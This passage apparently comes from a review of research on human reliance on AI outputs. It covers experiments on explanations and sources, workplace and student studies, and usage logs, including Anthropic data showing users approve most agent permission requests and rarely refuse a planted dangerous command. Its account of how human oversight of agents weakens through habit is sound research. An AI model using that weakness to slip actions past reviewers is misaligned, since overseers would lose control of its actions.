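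Three experiments with single outputs measured acceptance of both right and wrong answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant asks clarifying questions before it answers. Each of the 180 participants saw three answers on different topics. One possible task was choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the assistant's answer then followed their preferences. Two of the three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the mistake by checking the answer against them.

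In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI. The AI's answers covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most participants. Each of its five groups of 25 people received a different kind of explanation or none.

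This table shows how acceptance changed from the plain version in each experiment. The values of *d*′ and *c* come from the average acceptance rates:

| What changed | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0 → −0.38 |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | −0.33 → −0.17 | −0.61 → −0.86 |
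| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | −0.33 → 0.15 | −0.61 → −0.55 |
| Argument for the answer (*False Trust*) | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% | 0.16 → 0.44 | −0.18 → −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against (*False Trust*) | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% | 0.16 → 0.54 | −0.18 → −0.19 |
| The model's full reasoning (*False Trust*) | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% | 0.16 → 0.57 | −0.18 → −0.39 |

Some values of *d*′ are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

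The results for clarifying questions fit the second reading best. People accepted more answers of both kinds and were hardly any better at telling them apart. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in it didn't differ significantly. Zheng and colleagues call this feeling of being understood by the assistant "perceived understanding", but they didn't test how well users understood the answers.

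Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers suited people better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. But people also accepted 60% of the answers that broke a requirement on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the broken requirement was on another topic. Having their preference met may have made them feel the whole topic was settled. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalised answer, because the same people got both.

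Kim and colleagues found that explanations that only supported the answer also increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. So a convincing explanation may stop people from asking again when they need to.

By contrast, sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers, even though the sources raised their confidence when the answer was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. So higher confidence doesn't always mean worse judgement. People opened a source for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources and no explanation. If the whole 10-point fall in acceptance came from these cases, opening a source must have changed people's decisions in more than a third of them.

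A few explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. This supports the first reading, since a reader has to follow an explanation to notice that it contradicts itself. But only three questions had such explanations, and they may have differed in other ways.

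The *False Trust* paper concludes that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in its own figures that ability, measured by *d*′, rose just as much when people saw the model's full reasoning. The introduction also says that one-sided explanations and reasoning increased false trust, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, with no explanation. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a larger study could easily rank the explanations differently.

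That experiment measured self-rated understanding by asking people whether the explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. When people said the model's full reasoning had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Higher self-rated understanding was associated with accepting the answer, but not with judging it correctly. People gave the rating after judging the answer, so believing the answer may have affected the rating, rather than the reverse.

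These results therefore give both readings some support. Supporting explanations and clarifying questions tend to increase acceptance, while sources and opposing arguments seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. None of these experiments tested understanding, so the improvements in *d*′ don't show that people understood more. Someone who reads an argument against an answer might learn why the answer is wrong, or might only take the argument as a warning.

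### Less confidence and less checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a case in which people became less confident but did not check more. This suggests that making people confident is not the only way explanations reduce checking. The study's 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right about half of them. They could open links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

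One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. With scores for each step, people's confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. But they searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores. They also opened fewer links, though the paper gives conflicting rates, so the size of that fall is unclear. Shading on words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

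People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking the answer themselves. The display for each step also rearranged the answer into a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, so the scores may not have been the only cause. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the answer or the scores.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. People who checked less didn't do measurably worse, probably because the questions were so hard that checking often failed. One participant reported checking answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got only half right. A researcher who counts checking as a good action should therefore also record whether the check could have found the error.

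### Where a correct suggestion gets lost

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote or chose the AI's answers beforehand. In a real conversation, the user's messages affect what the AI says. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied such conversations with 1,298 people in the UK in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Participants read medical scenarios, then said which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever method they would normally use.

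When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the comparison group. In the transcripts, the chatbots named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations or more. When they named none, it was often because people had left out symptoms. Around half of the relevant conditions they did name were missing from people's final answers.

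The second loss matters most for the next action, but it has several possible causes. Someone may not have understood the suggestion, may have understood it but thought it was wrong, or may have preferred another condition the chatbot mentioned. The researchers didn't test understanding at that point. Asking people what the chatbot had suggested, and whether they believed it, would distinguish people who missed the right condition from those who rejected it.

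### When checking costs too much

People may also understand an output well enough and still decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check finds and fixes the error, *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *C* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the office worker thinks there is a 10% chance that the conversion is wrong by $40, and an 80% chance that she would find the error. Checking is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × $40, or $3.20, to her. If it takes ten minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, it costs $5, so she skips it. If she learns that the agent usually picks the wrong day's rate, she might raise *p*, her estimate of the chance of an error, to 90%. Checking would then be worth $28.80, and she would do it. If a link to the employer's rule instead cut the check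 to two minutes, it would cost $1, and she would do it without understanding the conversion any better.

Some participants in the experiments made this sort of choice openly. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Both knew about the problem, so displaying it more clearly would probably not have changed their decisions.

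The rewards in experiments can make checking even less attractive. In the fact-checking study, He and colleagues paid a bonus of 5 pence for each correct answer and expected each claim to take two or three minutes. That time was worth 27 to 40 pence at the study's pay rate of £8 an hour. Kim and colleagues found that 189 of their 308 participants never opened a source.

Zheng and colleagues paid the same bonus to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks, whether or not they found any mistakes. Accepting an answer took one click, while asking for a change meant writing a request. After the study, the researchers explained each broken requirement and asked people whether they had noticed it:

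| What people said afterwards | Answers | Kept the faulty part |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed this problem | 162 | 24% |
| Suspected something was wrong | 84 | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% |

People who only suspected a problem kept the faulty part almost as often as people who noticed nothing. Those who could identify the problem usually asked for a change. This suggests that understanding affects action, and that knowing what is wrong matters much more than a vague doubt. But people reported what they had noticed after hearing what the mistake was, so some may have wrongly remembered noticing or suspecting it. The people who identified problems may also have been more willing to write requests.

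The 24% who noticed a problem and kept the faulty part may have thought it too small to matter, or not worth the effort of writing about. To find out, researchers could teach a random half of the workers how the agent chooses its exchange rate, and separately offer a random half a large bonus for a correct report. Everyone would take the same short test after acting. If the bonus increased checking among untaught workers without raising their test scores, the effort involved would explain at least part of why they hadn't checked. If teaching increased corrections even without the bonus, and mainly when the lesson covered the rate rather than another part of the task, understanding would be a more likely cause.

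## Observation of people at work with AI

Experiments usually give people only a few ways to respond to an output. At work, people also decide how to divide a task, how much of it to hand over to the AI and when to look at the result. Researchers can study those decisions by watching people do whole tasks or by reading logs of their AI use.

### A data task with a hidden flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent. There were five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They thought aloud while working and had 30 minutes for a task from a data scientist hiring test that had originally allowed several days.

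Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data such as the hours each employee spends on meetings and email. The data didn't record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. So before they could train the model, they had to invent a label, a column marking each employee as a leaver or a stayer.

When the researchers gave an agent only the instructions, it built the label from the same data it then used to predict that label. For example, if the agent marks everyone who spends more than 20 hours a week in meetings as a leaver, a model trained on meeting hours will predict the label almost perfectly by learning the 20-hour cutoff, without learning anything about who actually leaves. In these trials, accuracy reached about 90% or more, and the notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) looked finished.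 One way to avoid the flaw is to use data from earlier weeks to predict a label taken from a later week.

Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a trained model. Eleven of those models had the flaw, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, spotted the flaw or deliberately avoided it. Two others had agents check the work and produced complete notebooks, but still didn't find the flaw. The AI model that helped the researchers grade the notebooks also sometimes missed it.

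Ma and colleagues tested understanding with five questions: which model the participant had built, how they had made the label, which data the model used, whether the original data recorded who had left, and whether the model had the flaw. They gave each answer full, half or no credit, and left out questions about parts of the work a participant hadn't reached.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
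| People | 8 | 12 |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which data the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Ran the whole model and showed its outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for sound method | 59% | 50% |

Participants counted as experts if they had reported more experience and confidence in data science beforehand. On average, experts scored more than twice as high as the others on understanding, but scores varied so much that the gap could be due to chance. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One low-scoring expert had handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

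Two researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the decision-making each participant had kept. They compared these ratings with the other scores using Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Participants who kept more of the decision-making understood more (+0.73) but completed less of the task (−0.59). At one extreme, a designer pasted in the instructions, asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements, and finished with a complete notebook and an understanding score of zero. At the other, a data scientist answered every question correctly but earned only one of the eight points for completeness.

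These correlations don't show that doing more of the work improves understanding. Participants chose how to work, and those who already knew data science may have found it easier to stay involved. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off, because people who had built less had fewer questions to answer and less to explain. The researchers judged both involvement and understanding from the same recordings, so people who talked more about their work may have scored higher on both. The more involved participants might have finished too if they had been given several days instead of 30 minutes. Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The study does show that people can submit a complete notebook without understanding it.

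Working without AI, participants then reviewed a plan and another notebook, both containing planted errors. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out employees who didn't use the tool under study. Nobody noticed that the notebook reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, while its text explained what a negative correlation would mean. To catch that error, participants had to compare the text with the numbers, much as Wu and colleagues' participants had to compare an agent's output with the original request.

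### What people said about delegating

Before the session, participants had used the same five-level scale to describe the role of AI agents in their work. Novices' answers implied an average of 1.08 levels more human involvement than the researchers later observed. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Experts were close to their stated level on average, although individuals differed in both directions.

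Ma and colleagues conclude that novices overclaim their involvement, but the survey asked about "the role AI agents can play in your job", not about what participants would do in this task. None of the novices was a data scientist, so a designer, for example, could truthfully say that agents need a lot of guidance in design, then let one lead on an unfamiliar data task. Asking "Who made most of the decisions in the task you just did?" would be a fairer test of whether people know how much they delegate.

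People who had reported more trust in AI beforehand felt more confident in their final output (rho +0.68), but their notebooks were not reliably more complete or more sound.

### What students did after each reply

In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded 14 students from introductory programming courses as they worked on three programs: one that finds the largest number in a series, a countdown timer, and a game of their own design. The students could use any resource they liked. The researchers divided the recordings into 552 segments, averaging 49 seconds each, and labelled what the student was doing in each.

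| What students did with the AI's replies | Students | Average time per student |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to understand generated code | 8 | 3.9 min |
| Edited code with the AI's guidance | 7 | 2.8 min |
| Read a plan | 3 | 1.8 min |
| Chose between ideas | 5 | 1.7 min |
| Read about a concept | 4 | 1.6 min |
| Copied code | 11 | 1.4 min |
| Read an explanation of a bug | 4 | 1.1 min |
| Read about syntax | 5 | 1.0 min |
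| Adapted generated code | 7 | 0.8 min |

Each average covers only the students who did that activity. Copying was the most common response, but the students who tried to understand generated code spent much longer on it. A researcher with only the finished programs would have seen the copied code but not the time students spent reading. The recordings don't show how much the students understood, though. One student who had copied code for the timer admitted not knowing the meaning of the command that makes the program wait.

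Students often used the AI's replies in ways that didn't match their requests, partly because the AI gave them more than they wanted. One student asked for other game ideas, received a complete game and used most of it. Another asked for help getting started and spent nine minutes working with a full solution. Hak and colleagues report that 79% of students requested a full solution at least once, but they counted students who pasted in the problem without further instructions. Some of those students may have wanted only a hint.

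In interviews, eight students said they used AI only after trying their own solution or other kinds of help, but the recordings showed most students turning to it as soon as their code failed to compile. In an earlier survey, 43% said they used a debugger, a tool for running code step by step to find faults. Nobody used one during the study, though the tasks may have been too short to need one. The researchers recruited only students who already used AI for coursework, so the results don't describe students in general.

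### Estimating how much work the AI replaced

Labelling recordings by hand is slow. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, used AI models to do much of it. Their software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a model turns them into a list of *n* steps. Another model finds the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed without it, which gives a longer list of *m* steps. The offloading score is the share of steps that the AI saved:

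(*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose the office worker prepares her report in six steps, one of which is asking the agent to convert the francs. Without the agent, she would have to find the dates, look up the rates, multiply the amounts and check the results. Replacing one step with four gives nine steps, so her score is (9 − 6) ÷ 9, or 0.33. The score would be the same whether she understood the conversion or never looked at it.

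To test the score, the researchers asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). Neither self-reported mental effort nor the share of code that came from AI differed significantly between the groups.

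But a much simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, also differed between the groups, at 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). Imagining what people would have done without AI may therefore add little. It also introduces errors, because a beginner might need far more steps than the average person, or be unable to do the work at all.

The developers then answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Those with higher offloading scores got slightly lower marks, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance with 40 people. When Padmakumar and colleagues removed a group of 11 who relied heavily on AI and still did well, the correlation became −0.440. Removing the people who least fit a pattern usually makes it look stronger, so this is poor evidence for a score above which people rely on AI too much. Five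 of the 11 said they used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and they may have learned from it.

The researchers also had a model label how people used each AI output. People with one hour reused outputs directly more often (25.6% versus 11.9%) and rejected them less often (15.6% versus 22.8%). However, the model's instructions defined an output as rejected if there was no visible evidence that the person had used it. Someone who read an explanation, understood it and saw no need to change anything could therefore count as having rejected it.

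### Usage records at scale

AI companies can study far more people, but usually with less information about each. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The company couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it used an AI model to judge this from the transcripts.

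By the strictest measure, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. But a model also judged expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may look more expert because the session went well. This problem resembles the flaw in the employee model, and testing users' knowledge before they started would avoid it.

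Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the Claude chatbot during one week in January. Users built on or refined earlier replies in 85.7% of them, but a high share is to be expected because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question its reasoning (3.1 points). They may have trusted work that looked finished. They may also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, and Anthropic acknowledges that the conversations would not show this.

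According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may read plans more carefully than permission requests, or they may reject plans as a routine way to ask for changes. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

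To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. As more people use that check, logs will contain fewer human approvals to study.

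Interruptions are also hard to interpret. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching closely for mistakes, or they may interrupt because they no longer approve each action and have no other way to correct the agent while it works.

Public records raise similar problems. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months.

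Reviewers may have approved more because they had learned that the agents were reliable, had too much to review, or got into the habit of approving code without reading it properly. Yu and colleagues favour habit combined with a growing workload, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. But reviewers often write comments to request changes, so they would also approve more and comment less if the code improved, and the researchers had no measure of whether it did. The wording of the comments doesn't help much either, because comments in this kind of data are short. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a median length of 11 words.

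### What a logged action can mean

The same entry in a log can result from very different states of mind:

| What the log shows | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Accepts the output without edits | The user understood it, trusted it, was in a hurry, or didn't care whether it was right |
| Asks a follow-up question | The user was confused, or understood the output well enough to see a gap |
| Interrupts the agent | The user saw a mistake, changed their mind, or lost patience |
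| Does nothing for ten minutes | The user was reading carefully, checking elsewhere, or making coffee |

Extra detail in the log can rule out some explanations. If the office worker accepted the conversion after one second, she can't have read it closely. But if she took 30 seconds, she may have been studying the exchange rate or answering the phone. Mozannar and colleagues told such cases apart by having programmers label recordings of their own work, but this labeling takes too long to use with thousands of users.

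### Asking about a random sample of steps

A company that already logs each step could ask users brief questions about a few of them. The questions should appear after the user has acted but before the next output. For the expense report, they could be: "Do you think these amounts are right?", "Which day's exchange rate did the agent use?" and "What was your main reason for doing what you did next?" The company can check the second answer against the agent's record, even if nobody knows yet whether the amounts are right. An expert could then check only the sampled outputs, to save time.

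Suppose the log contains 9,000 outputs that users accepted without edits and 1,000 that led to a follow-up question. A researcher picks 300 of each at random, with no more than one from any person. These results are invented, and "doubt it" includes people who weren't sure:

| Belief and test result | Accepted without edits | Asked a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it, pass | 90 | 60 |
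| Believe it, fail | 135 | 30 |
| Doubt it, pass | 15 | 135 |
| Doubt it, fail | 60 | 75 |

Of the 300 who accepted the output, 90 believed it and knew which rate the agent had used. Another 135 believed it without knowing the rate, so they were probably relying on trust. The remaining 75 accepted it despite doubting it. Knowing their reasons would help to distinguish haste ("I had no time to check") from indifference ("It didn't matter if it was wrong"). Among those who asked a follow-up question, 195 passed the test question, which suggests they were being careful, and 105 failed it, which suggests they were confused. However, one test question isn't enough to determine which explanation applies in any individual case.

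Because the sample includes a larger share of follow-up questions than the log does, the researcher has to weight each group's pass rate by its share of the log. In the sample, 300 of 600 people passed, or 50%. The pass rate was 35% among people who accepted the output and 65% among those who asked a question. Acceptances make up 90% of the log, so the estimate for all 10,000 steps is 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 65%, or 38%.

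Some people will reopen the output to find the answer, and the log can record this. Others will ignore the question, and they are probably busier or less interested than those who answer. The log covers both those who answer and those who don't, so the researcher can compare them. If people who ignored the question typically accepted the output after two seconds, and those who answered took eight, the share of all acceptances in which the person could have answered correctly is probably below 35%.
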